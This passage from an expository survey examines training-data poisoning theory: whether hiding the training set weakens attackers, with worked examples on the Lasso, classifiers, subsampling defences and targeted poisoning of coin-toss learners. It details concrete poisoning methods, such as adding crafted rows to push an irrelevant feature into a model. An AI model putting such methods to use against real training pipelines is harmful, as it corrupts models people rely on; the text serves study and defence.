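Cryptographers often define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the defender. Deng and colleagues wrote one game for each attacker. The data-oblivious game has four steps:

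1. The attacker, who knows the learner, the distribution and his budget of k examples, chooses k poisoned examples.
2. The challenger draws n clean examples from the distribution.
3. The challenger trains the learner twice, once on the clean examples alone and once on the clean and poisoned examples together.
4. The attacker wins if the two models select different features.

The data-aware game reverses the first two steps. The challenger draws the clean examples and shows them to the attacker, who then chooses the poison. Everything else is the same, so any difference in the chance of winning comes from seeing the sample. Neither game limits the attacker's computing time. The same approach works for attackers who delete or replace examples.

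Deng and colleagues also sorted published attacks by what they require. An attacker who takes typical examples and flips their labels at random doesn't need the training set. One who surrounds a chosen target with poisoned examples so that the model misclassifies it usually doesn't either. But attacks that optimise each poisoned example by calculating its effect on the trained model need the training set. An attacker who tampers with a stream of data falls in between, because he has seen past examples but not future ones.

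### Feature selection with the Lasso

The games concern feature selection, the task of finding which features determine an outcome. A researcher might have hundreds of measurements for each patient and want to know which affect the severity of a disease. Deng and colleagues give the example of a pharmaceutical company that poisons the data to make an irrelevant feature appear to matter, which helps it advertise a medicine.

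The learner is the Lasso, a standard method for this task. Let X be a table with n rows, one per patient, and d columns, one per feature, and let Y be the list of outcomes. The Lasso gives each feature a weight and chooses the list of weights θ that minimises

(1/n)‖Y − Xθ‖₂² + (2λ/n)‖θ‖₁.

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second is a regularization penalty, again scaled by λ, on the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty makes many weights exactly zero, and the Lasso selects the features with nonzero weights.

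Whether the Lasso includes a feature depends on what could be called the feature's score. This is the model's error (the outcome minus the prediction) times the feature's value, summed over all rows. A high score means the feature tends to be large where the model predicts too little, so including it would reduce the error. The Lasso leaves a feature out as long as its score stays between −λ and λ.

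This suggests a simple attack in which the attacker adds a row with a 1 in the target feature's column, zeros in all other columns, and an outcome of 1. As long as the target has no weight, the model predicts 0 for this row, so the error is 1 and the target's score rises by one point. If the score is negative, the attacker uses an outcome of −1 to lower it further. A feature with score a therefore needs about λ − |a| such rows. In the games, each poisoned row must have an outcome between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of its features can add up to at most 1. One row can therefore change a single feature's score by a full point or several features' scores by less.

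### Unstable features

By the theorem, for any budget k and any probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a feature-selection problem on which every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most ε₁, while some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε₂. For example, ε₁ could be one in a million and ε₂ could be 99.9%.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a finite sample, irrelevant features correlate slightly with the outcome by chance. Among very many irrelevant features, a few will come close to the threshold λ. Deng and colleagues call a feature unstable if k poisoned rows are enough to push it into the model. Knowing the distribution doesn't help predict which features will be unstable, because all the irrelevant ones are equally likely to be.

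In the simplest case, exactly one of d irrelevant features is unstable, and the attacker can push only one. A data-aware attacker can calculate the scores to find the unstable feature and succeeds nearly every time, while a data-oblivious attacker has to guess and succeeds about once in d tries. Deng and colleagues also built such a case by hand, giving one column a score of exactly λ − k and then shuffling the columns so that only someone who saw the table could find it.

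With random data, the number of features matters a great deal. In a table with 300 rows, where each irrelevant feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors are also about 1 in size, the scores of irrelevant features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √300, or about 17. If λ is 80 and the budget is ten rows, the attacker needs a feature whose score is between 70 and 80 or between −80 and −70. About one in 20,000 irrelevant features qualifies. A data-oblivious attacker, who must also guess the sign, succeeds about once in 40,000 tries.

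| Irrelevant features | Data-aware attacker wins | Data-oblivious attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.0025% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 0.0025% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 0.0025% |
| 500,000 | almost always | 0.0025% |

Each additional feature gives the data-aware attacker another chance of finding an unstable one, but it doesn't help the data-oblivious attacker, who has to pick blindly. Spreading his ten rows over several features doesn't help him either, because small pushes on two features are less likely to get either over the threshold than one large push on a single feature.

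The general proof follows the same plan. Deng and colleagues first set the threshold high enough to defeat blind attacks, at

λ = 2k + σ√(2(n + k) ln(2/ε₁)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature values. The term 2k allows for rows that move a score by more than one point. They then add irrelevant features until the chance that at least one is unstable reaches ε₂. In the example with 300 rows, a 99% chance takes about 94,000 features.

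### When the secret stops mattering

In the theorem, λ rises with the budget k. If the problem is fixed instead, a large enough budget makes hiding the data useless. A feature outside the model has a score of at least −λ, so 2λ rows will push it past λ whatever the sample looks like. With λ at 80, 160 rows always suffice, and 80 rows give a blind attacker an even chance. A data-aware attacker with enough features to choose from needs only ten rows. In this example, hiding the table means that a fairly reliable attack needs about eight times as many rows, which is useful but much weaker protection than a good cipher gives a message.

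With enough clean data, however, the Lasso can resist even attackers who have seen all of it. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about normally distributed data with s relevant features. If λ grows as recommended with the number of features d, and n is much larger than s log d + s⁴k², then with probability at least 3/4 no set of k poisoned rows of bounded size can change which features are selected. So secrecy matters when the attacker's budget is too small for a blind attack but large enough to exploit a chance pattern in the sample.

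The result also depends on the limit on poisoned rows. If every feature value in a row could be as large as 1, a single row could push thousands of features at once, and the attacker would have much less need to know which one to target. A version of the paper states that the question remains open under this weaker limit.

An earlier experiment on the Lasso, with poison limited in this weaker way, found hardly any benefit from secrecy. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) trained the Lasso and two related methods to detect malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords. One attacker had the 300 training files, and the other had only a surrogate set of 300 different files from the same source. The two attackers did about equally well. Poison making up less than 5% of the training set made the Lasso's choice of features almost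 random, and at 20% its error rate rose from 2% to 20%.

This does not contradict the theorem. Xiao and colleagues limited each keyword count separately, so one poisoned file could change many features at once. They used 114 features rather than hundreds of thousands, and their attacker wanted to cause as many errors as possible, not to exploit one accident in the data. But malware detection is a much more typical security problem than the one in the theorem, and hiding the training set gave little protection there.

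### Experiments with partial knowledge

Deng and colleagues tested their result on artificial, normally distributed data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, and found that attackers who couldn't see the training data were much weaker than those who could. They also varied the share of the data the attacker knew from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, using 30 random splits, and the attack improved gradually as that share rose. Attackers without the data could also be much weaker on the real datasets they tested: Boston house prices, three sets of biological measurements (TOX, Prostate_GE and SMK), and the MNIST handwritten digits.

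An attacker had to know more of the training set to benefit when the data was noisier. Knowing a small part of it helped on MNIST, but the noisy gene data required more. In some experiments, even an attacker who knew 20% of the data did little better than one who knew none of it.

The difference arises because a feature's score is a sum over rows. If a feature scores highly by accident, the rows the attacker can see don't help him predict its score on the rows he can't. In the example with λ at 80 and 500,000 features, suppose the attacker sees 20% of the rows and targets the feature with the highest score in them. That feature will score about 38 on the visible rows, but the other 240 rows are as likely to lower its score as to raise it. He wins only about 1.5% of the time, or about 15% if he sees half the rows. But if a feature scores highly because of a real pattern, such as a pixel that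 is usually dark in a particular digit, the pattern appears in any reasonable part of the data, so he can find it from a small part.

Hiding the training sample therefore protects best against attacks that exploit chance patterns in it. An attacker can learn real patterns from other data of the same kind, and the theorem's data-oblivious attacker already knows them because he knows the distribution. An attacker who knows 0% of a real dataset and has no other source is weaker than the theorem's attacker, so the gaps measured on real data may overstate what a defender gains by hiding the sample from a well-informed outsider.

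### Classifiers

In an appendix, Deng and colleagues prove a similar result for classification. The examples are points in a plane, and a line through the origin separates the two classes. The learner picks the line that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attacker adds a fraction ε of poisoned points to raise the error rate on new points.

The data-aware attacker finds the line the learner would choose and rotates it until just under εn clean points lie on the wrong side. He then places his εn poisoned points on the original line, labelled so that it misclassifies all of them. The rotated line now makes slightly fewer errors in total, so the learner chooses it, and its error rate on new points is of order ε. A data-oblivious attacker has to place the points without knowing which way the true line runs. Only poison close to that line has any effect, and on average only a share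 of about 2ε lands there, so the damage is of order ε². At ε = 1%, the data-aware attacker causes an error rate of roughly 1%, and the data-oblivious attacker causes one of 0.02%.

In an experiment with 1,000 points, 20 trials and values of ε up to 20%, the data-aware attack raised the error rate in proportion to ε, while three blind strategies that placed points at random had no consistent effect.

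This is weaker evidence for hiding the training set than it seems. In the Lasso game, the data-oblivious attacker knows the distribution, but here he does not know the true line, which is what the learner is trying to find. The gap may therefore come from not knowing the line. The experiment supports this reading, because the formula for the data-aware attacker's poison uses only the true line and ε, so anyone who knew the line could have carried out the same attack without seeing the training set.

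The appendix has a clearer result for attackers who delete examples. An attacker who sees the data deletes the points closest to the true line, which leaves the learner unable to locate the line and causes an error of order ε. An attacker who deletes rows without seeing them only leaves the learner with a smaller but still representative sample. Even knowing the true line wouldn't help this attacker, who can't tell which rows lie near it.

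Researchers have since found similar gaps in other settings. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who can add only correctly labelled examples. One well-known classification algorithm has a nearly optimal error rate on clean data. An attacker who sees the n clean examples and adds n more can raise its expected error to 25%, even on a very simple problem. If he must choose his examples without seeing the clean ones, the algorithm's error rate stays proportional to 1/n however many he adds.

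Secrecy thus makes a large difference to this algorithm, but changing the algorithm removes most of the need for secrecy. Larsen and colleagues also prove that a learner that picks any rule consistent with all the examples does at most a logarithmic factor worse than the best rate on honest data, even against an attacker who sees everything. This guarantee requires correct labels, which most poisoners would not supply.

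In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) describe a class of distributions, which they call somewhat contrived, where hiding the sample makes the attacker weaker. A learner can estimate an unknown distribution from this class if the attacker adds points without seeing the sample, but not if the attacker sees it first, however much data the learner collects. For problems with a finite number of possible examples, however, a general theorem by Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, shows that a defender can make up for the loss of secrecy by collecting more data and training on a random subset of it.

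### Attackers who do not know the distribution

*Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) studies an attacker who knows much less than a data-oblivious one. This blind attacker sees neither the training set nor the learner's algorithm, and knows only a family to which the data's distribution belongs, such as all distributions with a mean between −1 and 1 and limited spread. One example in the paper is a person who feeds false data to an online service to stop it from inferring their income or medical history.

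The analysis measures how much harm this attacker can do to any learner, including the best possible one, as a loss of effective sample size. If poison reduces 1,000 examples to an effective 100, the lower bound on the learner's error is the same as with 100 clean examples.

In what they call the mimic attack, the attacker draws poison from the same family as the honest data, and the learner doesn't know which member of the family he chose. If the poisoned fraction is η, the effective sample size falls from n to

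n(1 − 2η)²/η.

At η = 40%, 1,000 examples are worth at most about 100 clean ones. At 50% or more, the learner cannot succeed even with unlimited data, because it cannot tell which half of the data is clean. At 25%, the formula gives n, so the bound shows no loss.

In the uniform attack, the attacker spreads poison evenly over all possible values. This can do harm even if the learner knows the attacker's strategy. For data in a space of volume 1, the effective sample size is at most n(1 − η)²/η, where n is the number of training examples and η is the fraction poisoned. If 80% of 1,000 examples are poisoned, the effective sample size is at most 50, even though 200 examples are honest. Below 50% poison, this bound is no stronger than the obvious one, which is the number of honest examples.

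These results show that secrecy cannot make a learner completely safe, because an attacker who knows almost nothing can still do damage that no learner can undo. But they involve poisoning budgets far larger than the 1% that made SpamBayes nearly useless. The figures are compatible because Beatson and colleagues calculated the harm to every possible learner, while SpamBayes was one rather fragile learner. They also note that their bounds may not be tight. They left the attacker who knows the distribution but not the sample for future work, and Deng and colleagues later studied this data-oblivious attacker.

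### Is this security through obscurity?

Deng and colleagues argue that hiding the training set does not make their attacker weaker, because the attacker still knows every detail of the algorithm and the data distribution. The attacker lacks only the knowledge of which training set was randomly drawn, which they compare to the secret randomness that cryptography depends on.

The reply is sound for the theorem, where the system stays secure even though its whole design is public. It is less convincing for real training sets, because outsiders may know part of the data and the defender cannot replace it as they could a key. The unstable feature is also much easier to guess than a key. Guessing a 128-bit key takes on the order of 2¹²⁸ attempts, while guessing the unstable feature among 500,000 takes at most 500,000, and an attacker with a larger budget does not need to guess.

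Deng and colleagues think their result is most useful in systems that already keep training data secret. Several hospitals, for example, could train a shared model with a cryptographic protocol that lets each see only its own records. A dishonest hospital would know roughly what patients' data looks like but not what the others had contributed, which is close to the data-oblivious game. They add that protection against poisoning would give organisations a selfish reason to keep people's data private. They distinguish this protection from differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and protects against poisoning even if the attacker has seen the entire training set.

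## How much protection can a hidden training set give in general?

Deng and colleagues compared their two attackers against one learner with a fixed amount of data. A defender whose training set might leak could also switch to a different learner or collect more examples. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how hard it would be to get the same protection in other ways.

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2022), Blanc, Lange and colleagues began the systematic study of this question by asking whether every learner that withstands data-oblivious attackers has a counterpart that withstands data-aware ones equally well. They proved that this is true for a large class of learners, and for all learners if the attacker only adds data. They conjectured that one simple change to the learner would also work in the remaining cases. Blanc and Valiant proved the conjecture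 in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024, revised October 2026).

### Why the learner may have to change

Blanc and colleagues describe a procedure that counts the heads in a long series of coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number is a multiple of 100. It answers "yes" about 1% of the time, and a data-oblivious attacker can hardly change that rate. A data-aware attacker can count the heads and get either answer by changing at most 50 tosses. Nobody would use this procedure, but the Lasso's sensitivity to chance patterns is a milder form of the same weakness.

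Statistical-query algorithms don't have this weakness because they use the data only through averages, such as the share of messages that contain the word "invoice", and must work even when each average is off by up to a set tolerance. In a large enough sample, chance patterns move these averages by less than the tolerance, so an attacker gains almost nothing by seeing those patterns. Blanc and colleagues proved that such algorithms, without modification, do about as well against data-aware attackers as against data-oblivious ones. As far as they knew, every existing algorithm with a proof of robustness to hostile data could take this form, which suggests that secrecy would add little to the methods with the best guarantees.

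### Pricing the attacker's changes

Blanc and Valiant cover many kinds of poisoning at once by describing each kind with a cost function ρ(x, y), the cost of changing record x into record y. Leaving a record alone has cost 0, and a forbidden change has infinite cost. The attacker can make any set of changes whose average cost over the sample is at most 1. For an attacker who can replace a fraction η of the records, each replacement has cost 1/η. At η = 2%, each replacement has cost 50, so the attacker can replace up to 20 records in a sample of 1,000.

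| What the attacker can do | Cost of one change | Options per record (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace records with anything | 1/η | all possible records |
| Flip labels, with two classes | 1/η | 2 |
| Delete records | 1/η | 2 |
| Add records | free, but only in empty slots | all possible records |

The number d, called the degree, is the number of things an attacker can turn a record into, including the record itself. To model additions, a fraction η of the sample consists of empty slots that the attacker can fill.

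A data-oblivious attacker must choose a rule for altering records in advance, with an expected cost of at most 1 per record. The rule can depend on the record it alters ("delete half of all messages that mention an invoice"), but not on the rest of the sample. The learner then receives independent draws from a corrupted distribution.

### The theorem

The change that makes a learner safe is subsampling. Suppose the original learner needs n records. The defender collects a larger number m, which the attacker may corrupt, then picks n of them at random and runs the original learner on those. By Blanc and Valiant's theorem, it is enough to collect

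m = O(n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴)

records, where O stands for an unspecified constant factor and ε is the difference that the defender is willing to tolerate. Take any yes-or-no test of the finished model, such as whether it lets a particular advertisement through. The best data-aware attacker against the subsampling learner and the best data-oblivious attacker against the original learner have the same chance of getting a "yes", to within ε.

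The result also covers attackers with intermediate knowledge. One adds records to a stream after seeing only the earlier records, and another chooses all the records it will add before the defender collects any data. If the learner subsamples, both do about as well as an attacker who sees all the data before adding records.

Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data makes a learner only slightly more robust than public data does. They also advise practitioners to try subsampling if they are unsure which kind of attacker they face.

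The theorem only preserves robustness that a learner already has against data-oblivious attackers. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, required no knowledge of the victim's mailbox. If 1% of the m messages come from the attacker, about 1% of the n messages in the subsample do too, and the filter fails as before.

### Why a random subsample helps

Blanc and Valiant illustrate the idea with fair coin tosses, half of which the attacker can change. A data-aware attacker sees which side came up more often and changes the rest to match. If the learner then draws two tosses, it gets two heads or two tails, with equal probability. No single data-oblivious attack has this effect, because the tosses would be independent, and two independent tosses that each come up heads half the time disagree half the time.

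However, a data-oblivious attacker could flip his own coin and then commit to making every toss heads or every toss tails, which produces exactly the same pairs. He does not need the coin, because one of the two plans must work at least as well as their average. The data-aware attacker therefore does no better than the better of these two data-oblivious attacks.

The proof extends this to every attack by revealing k of the m corrupted records, chosen at random. By the pinning lemma, which researchers in statistical physics and computer science discovered independently, a moderate k accounts for nearly all the dependence among the other records. A draw of n from the rest then looks almost like n independent draws, as it would under a data-oblivious attack. Blanc and Valiant need k to be about n² ln d/ε².

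The proof must also show that a data-oblivious attacker could produce the resulting corruption without exceeding its corruption limit. An attacker can change each record to at most d possible values, so the k revealed records carry at most k ln d nats of information about the honest versions of the others. Spread over m records, this information shifts the distribution of a single record by about √(k ln d/m), and the joint distribution of n records by up to n times as much. Setting the total shift equal to ε and substituting for k gives m = n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴, the bound in the theorem.

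### What the guarantee costs

The bound grows quickly. Leaving out the unknown constant, it gives these figures:

| Records the learner uses (n) | Tolerance (ε) | Attacker's power | Records to collect (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | deletes records | 4.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | deletes records | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.01 | deletes records | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 | replaces records of 1,000 yes-or-no features | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

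In the first row, the defender collects almost 60 records for every person on Earth and trains on 100 of them. The theorem shows that more data can always replace secrecy when the number of possible records is finite, but nobody could apply it in practice. "Only slightly more robust" means here that the amount of data grows as a fixed power of n, which theorists usually regard as a modest increase but a company with 1,000 labelled emails could not manage.

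The bound may be far too pessimistic for most or even all problems. For attackers who delete records, the hardest known problem requires about n² records, so the worst-case exponent is between 2 and 4. Subsampling also cannot avoid some dependence on d, since Blanc and Valiant construct learners for which it fails unless m is at least about n ln d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

No other method could do dramatically better than subsampling. Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for a fixed tolerance, if any algorithm can neutralise the attacker's knowledge with m records, subsampling can do it with about m².

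### Problems where secrecy saves data

The problem that requires n² records is to estimate how many values an unknown set contains. The set has at most M values, and each record is a random draw from it, with all values equally likely. The estimator counts repeats. In 5,000 draws, a set of 100,000 values produces about 125 matching pairs, and a set of a million produces about 12.

A data-aware attacker who can delete records finds the matching pairs and removes one record from each. For the smaller set, this takes about 125 deletions, or 2.5% of the sample, and leaves no repeats. A data-oblivious attacker can exclude 2.5% of the values in advance, but the remaining draws still contain about 120 pairs. Blanc and Valiant proved that about √M records are enough against the data-oblivious attacker, but the defender needs about M against the data-aware one. This gap exists even when the attacker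 can only delete records and cannot add fake ones.

Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a standard statistical problem. Each record consists of p measurements with normally distributed noise. The task is to decide whether all the measurements have mean 0 or whether their list of means, treated as a vector, has length at least α. This is how engineers detect a faint signal in noise. Apart from logarithmic factors, a data-aware attacker who corrupts a fraction η of the records makes the test require

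max(√p/α², pη²/α⁴)

records. The formula for data-oblivious attackers has four terms and is smaller for a range of small values of α and η. If p is 10,000, α is 1% and η is just below α, the formulas give roughly a million records against the data-oblivious attacker and 100 million against the data-aware one. In terms of n, the gap is n against n^(4/3).

A rough calculation shows where the term pη²/α⁴ comes from. A natural test adds up all n records and measures the length of the sum. If the data is pure noise, the sum points in a random direction and has a length of about √(np). An attacker who can see the data adds records that each have an inner product of about √(np) with the sum. These records are hard to single out, because about one honest record in six would have an inner product at least that large. Together, the attacker's ηn records raise the squared length of the sum by about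 2ηn√(np), while a real signal would raise it by n²α². Until n reaches a few times pη²/α⁴, the fake signal is at least as large as the real one. An attacker who has not seen the data does not know the direction of the sum, and so does not know which records to add.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, but their results limit its practical value. The test that exploits secrecy takes too much computation to be practical. They also designed a fast test for data-aware attackers, and proved that a broad class of fast algorithms needs about as many records as this test even when the attacker is data-oblivious. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that secrecy saves no data here if the test must run in a reasonable time. Secrecy also saves no data when the task is to estimate the means rather than test them, because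 the defender then needs about p/α² records against either attacker.

For the even simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) showed that seeing the sample helps an attacker no more than a slight increase in the poisoning budget would. For instance, defending against a data-aware attacker with a 1% budget takes at most a constant multiple of the data needed against a data-oblivious attacker with a 1.01% budget. At equal budgets, the gap is at most quadratic. It can still be large, because for some pairs of distributions a tiny increase in the budget greatly raises the number of records needed.

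### When more data does not help

In the class of distributions that Lechner and colleagues studied, no amount of data can compensate for a leaked training set. Each distribution has a hidden finite set. Most draws produce the same uninformative value, some produce a random element of the set, and a few produce an indicator, a value that identifies the set. A learner with uncorrupted data needs only one indicator to identify the set.

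Suppose the hidden set is very large. A data-aware attacker looks at the elements in the sample, picks a much smaller set that contains all of them, and adds indicators for that set. The learner sees indicators for two sets, both of which fit the data. It cannot assume that the larger set is the real one, because if the smaller set were real, the attacker could have added indicators for the larger one. A data-oblivious attacker would have to choose the smaller set in advance, and the sample would soon contain an element outside it.

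A small set produces more repeated elements, which would eventually reveal the attacker. But the class contains sets of every finite size, so for any sample, some set is too large to produce repeats.

This is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's theorem because the number of records it requires grows with ln d. N elements form 2^N possible sets, each with its own indicator, so ln d is at least 0.69N. The theorem therefore requires more data as N grows, and no finite amount is enough if N has no limit. Lechner and colleagues make the same point about distributions with unbounded support.

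A record of b bits stored on a computer has at most 2^b possible values, so ln d is at most 0.69b. Blanc and Valiant also limit the possible values of continuous measurements, by rounding them to the precision the learner uses. The impossibility result therefore does not strictly apply to stored data, although the extra data required can still be enormous.

### Reading the data and overwriting it

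An attacker who sees the training set can often also choose which honest records to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters for classifiers that have to learn in a reasonable time. In malicious noise, chance decides which records the attacker can replace, and he sees only the records that came before. In nasty noise, he sees the whole sample and chooses which records to replace.

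Malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent if a learner must work for every possible distribution of inputs. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently under malicious noise can also be learned efficiently under nasty noise at the same rate η, with the error rising by about η. The gap can be arbitrarily large if the distribution is fixed and known. Assuming standard cryptography is possible, there are problems where efficient learners withstand malicious noise at some rate but fail under nasty noise at a hundredth or a thousandth of that rate.

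In these problems the learner has to recover a key, and the training examples repeat each bit of it many times. Under malicious noise, the attacker can add examples that contradict a bit, but the learner notices the contradiction and treats the bit as unknown. Under nasty noise, the attacker can replace every example that reveals a bit, and so flip it without the learner noticing. The keys contain few 1s, so a small budget is enough to turn every 1 into a 0, which leaves the learner nothing to recover.

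This learner uses the contradictions as a clue. Many learners ignore them, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not change the output. If such a learner tolerates malicious noise at rate η, then it, or a modified version of it, tolerates nasty noise at any rate below about η/2.

Both attackers in Blanc and Valiant's theorem can remove honest examples, and the large gap comes mainly from this power. Defenders therefore have a reason to control who can delete or overwrite training records, as well as who can read them.

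The same work reduces the data the theorem requires for a small chance of failure. In Blanc and Valiant's bound, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the data by 100 million. Without an attacker, a defender could lower the chance of failure by splitting the data, training several models and keeping the one that does best on a held-out part. This can fail under nasty noise, because an attacker who sees everything can coordinate changes across all the parts, including the held-out one. Blanc, Huang and colleagues found a different procedure that works, and the data it requires grows only logarithmically as the acceptable failure probability shrinks.

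### The Lasso again

The Lasso separation holds for a fixed learner and a fixed amount of data, while the equivalence theorem lets the defender change both, so the two results are compatible. Blanc and colleagues noted in 2022 that the Lasso learner of Deng and colleagues would also succeed against a data-aware attacker if the learner subsampled its data first.

In the earlier example, with 300 clean rows, ten poisoned rows, 500,000 irrelevant features and a threshold of 80, the data-aware attacker almost always won. Suppose the defender now collects 300,000 clean rows, the attacker adds 10,000 poisoned rows to keep the same proportion of poison, and the Lasso runs on 310 of these rows, chosen at random.

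The attacker can still calculate every feature's score over the full table. The highest will be around 2,700, but that is only 2.7 per 300 rows. On the rows that the learner draws, chance moves the score up or down by about 17, which the attacker cannot predict without knowing which rows those are. He wins less than 0.01% of the time, compared with 0.0025% for the data-oblivious attacker in the original example.

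A thousand times more data thus removes nearly all of his advantage. The general bound would require far more, over 10²⁵ rows at ε = 0.1, even if each feature used only one bit. That bound has to cover every learner and every attack, whereas this calculation concerns a single weakness of the Lasso.

If the attacker can add only ten rows in total, subsampling helps in a simpler way, because the learner usually trains on clean data. A random 310 of the 300,010 rows will contain one of the attacker's rows only about 1% of the time. Guarantees for bagging, which trains many models on random subsamples and combines their predictions by vote, rely on this effect. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proves that, if all the records are different, the probability of drawing a corrupted record determines exactly how much the poison changes the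 distribution of subsamples.

That protection weakens as the proportion of poisoned records grows. If 1% are poisoned, a subsample of 310 contains at least one 96% of the time. Blanc and Valiant's theorem still applies, because it limits what the attacker gains from seeing the data, however many poisoned records the learner draws.

Either way, the defender has to collect many more records than the learner uses. A large email provider might be able to do this for its spam filter. Researchers who study a rare disease may have 300 patients and no prospect of finding 300,000, so a hidden table can give them protection that they could not get by collecting more data.

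## Do the learner's random choices have to stay secret?

Subsampling weakens a data-aware attacker only if he cannot tell which records the learner will draw. The defence therefore relies on hiding the random draw instead of the training set. A learner has private randomness if the attacker cannot see the outcome of the draw before he chooses the poison, and public randomness if he can.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues expected a randomly placed decision boundary to help only while the attacker has imperfect feedback about it. Later work shows that leaking the random choices can remove all of a learner's protection or none of it, depending on how the learner uses them.

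### An attacker with one target

These results concern an attacker who knows even more than a data-aware one. In instance-targeted poisoning, he sees the training set and also the test case that he wants the learner to get wrong. A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data, for example, knows his own application. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning*, defined the problem formally, and later papers study this version of it:

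1. The attacker picks the distribution of labelled examples.
2. Chance supplies n training examples and one test case from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees all of them and replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the result and predicts the label of the test case.

The learner's error is the probability that this prediction is wrong. The attacker can use his whole budget on one test case, and the learner doesn't know which one.

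Controlling a fixed fraction of the data, however small, can be enough for an attacker to make the learner fail. Gao and colleagues proved this for a problem in which a flat boundary separates the two classes. The attacker relabels the training examples in a small region around his target and in its mirror image. Any learner that keeps getting more accurate with more data will eventually learn these false labels too, and its error approaches 100%. In their experiments on real data, more accurate models such as convolutional neural networks tended to be more vulnerable. Two forms of regularization did not help, although the 2006 taxonomy had listed regularization as a defence against every causative attack.

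Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that a coarser learner limits the damage. Their bounds depend on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3, because lines can split three suitably placed points into any two groups but cannot do this for any set of four.

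If some rule in the set makes no errors on honest data, the best achievable error is of order dη. The learner that achieves this divides the training set into about 7ηn blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 examples and η = 1%, it trains 700 models on about 14 examples each, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of them. He can change the vote only if many of the other models were already wrong. A model learns very little from 14 examples, so some error remains however much data the defender collects. Hanneke and colleagues proved an upper bound of 42dη on this error, which is 12.6% for d = 3 and η = 0.1%.

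This learner makes no random choices, and making secret ones could reduce its error by at most a constant factor. This is because a distribution can contain rare cases, each with probability η/2, and the attacker can often relabel every training example of the one he is targeting. The learner then has no uncorrupted evidence about that case, and secret random choices cannot provide any.

Usually no rule in the set fits perfectly, so researchers measure the excess error, which is the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the set. Random choices make a large difference when no rule fits perfectly.

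### The poisoned coin

The simplest problem of this kind is to predict a coin toss. The training set is n tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and the test case is one more toss. The attacker sees every toss, including the test toss, and can change ηn of the training tosses. The percentages in the coin examples below follow from the rules of the game and the usual normal approximation, and are not from the papers.

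Suppose the coin is fair, n is 10,000 and η is 1%, so the attacker can change 100 tosses. Without an attack, any guess is wrong half the time. An obvious learner guesses whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it is usually within 100 of 5,000. If the next toss will be heads, the attacker changes up to 100 heads to tails, which fails only if there were originally more than 5,100 heads. The learner's guess is therefore wrong about 98% of the time. More data makes the learner's error rate worse, because the number of tosses the attacker can change grows with n, while the typical lead of one side grows only with √n.

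Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. Such a learner presumably guesses heads after seeing only heads and tails after seeing only tails, since otherwise it fails on a coin that always lands the same way. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner guesses heads changes continuously from 0 to 1, so it is exactly one half for some bias, and the attacker picks a coin with that bias. A theorem of Michel Talagrand then implies that almost every sequence of n tosses is within about √(n ln 2n) changes of one that produces the opposite guess. This is about 315 changes for 10,000 tosses and 3,800, or 0.4%, for a million. The paper states the result as an error of at least twice that of the best rule, but its proof gives an error close to 100%.

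### Why guessing at random helps

A learner could instead guess heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the share of heads in the training set goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The attacker can move the share by 0.01, which changes this probability by 0.05. With a fair coin, the learner is wrong about 55% of the time, compared with 98% for the majority vote.

The protection increases the learner's error when nobody attacks. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the best guess is always heads, but this learner guesses tails a quarter of the time, so its error is 47.5% instead of 45%. With an attack, its error is 52.5%, which is 7.5 percentage points more than if it always guessed heads. No other bias of the coin gives a larger excess.

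A wider ramp makes the attack less effective but also makes the learner's guesses on honest data less accurate. With a poisoning budget of η and a ramp of width w, the attack adds η/w to the error, and the ramp itself adds at most w/8 on honest data. The sum of these two terms is smallest at w = √(8η), where it equals √(η/2), or 7.1 percentage points for η = 1%.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that no learner can do fundamentally better. To do well on honest data, a learner must nearly always guess tails when the coin's bias is 0.4 and heads when it is 0.6. If η is 1%, the attacker can shift the bias by 0.01 in either direction, a range of 0.02, and ten steps of that size cover the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. The probability of guessing heads must rise by roughly a tenth on at least one of these steps, and the attacker picks a coin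 in the middle of that step.

### From coins to classifiers

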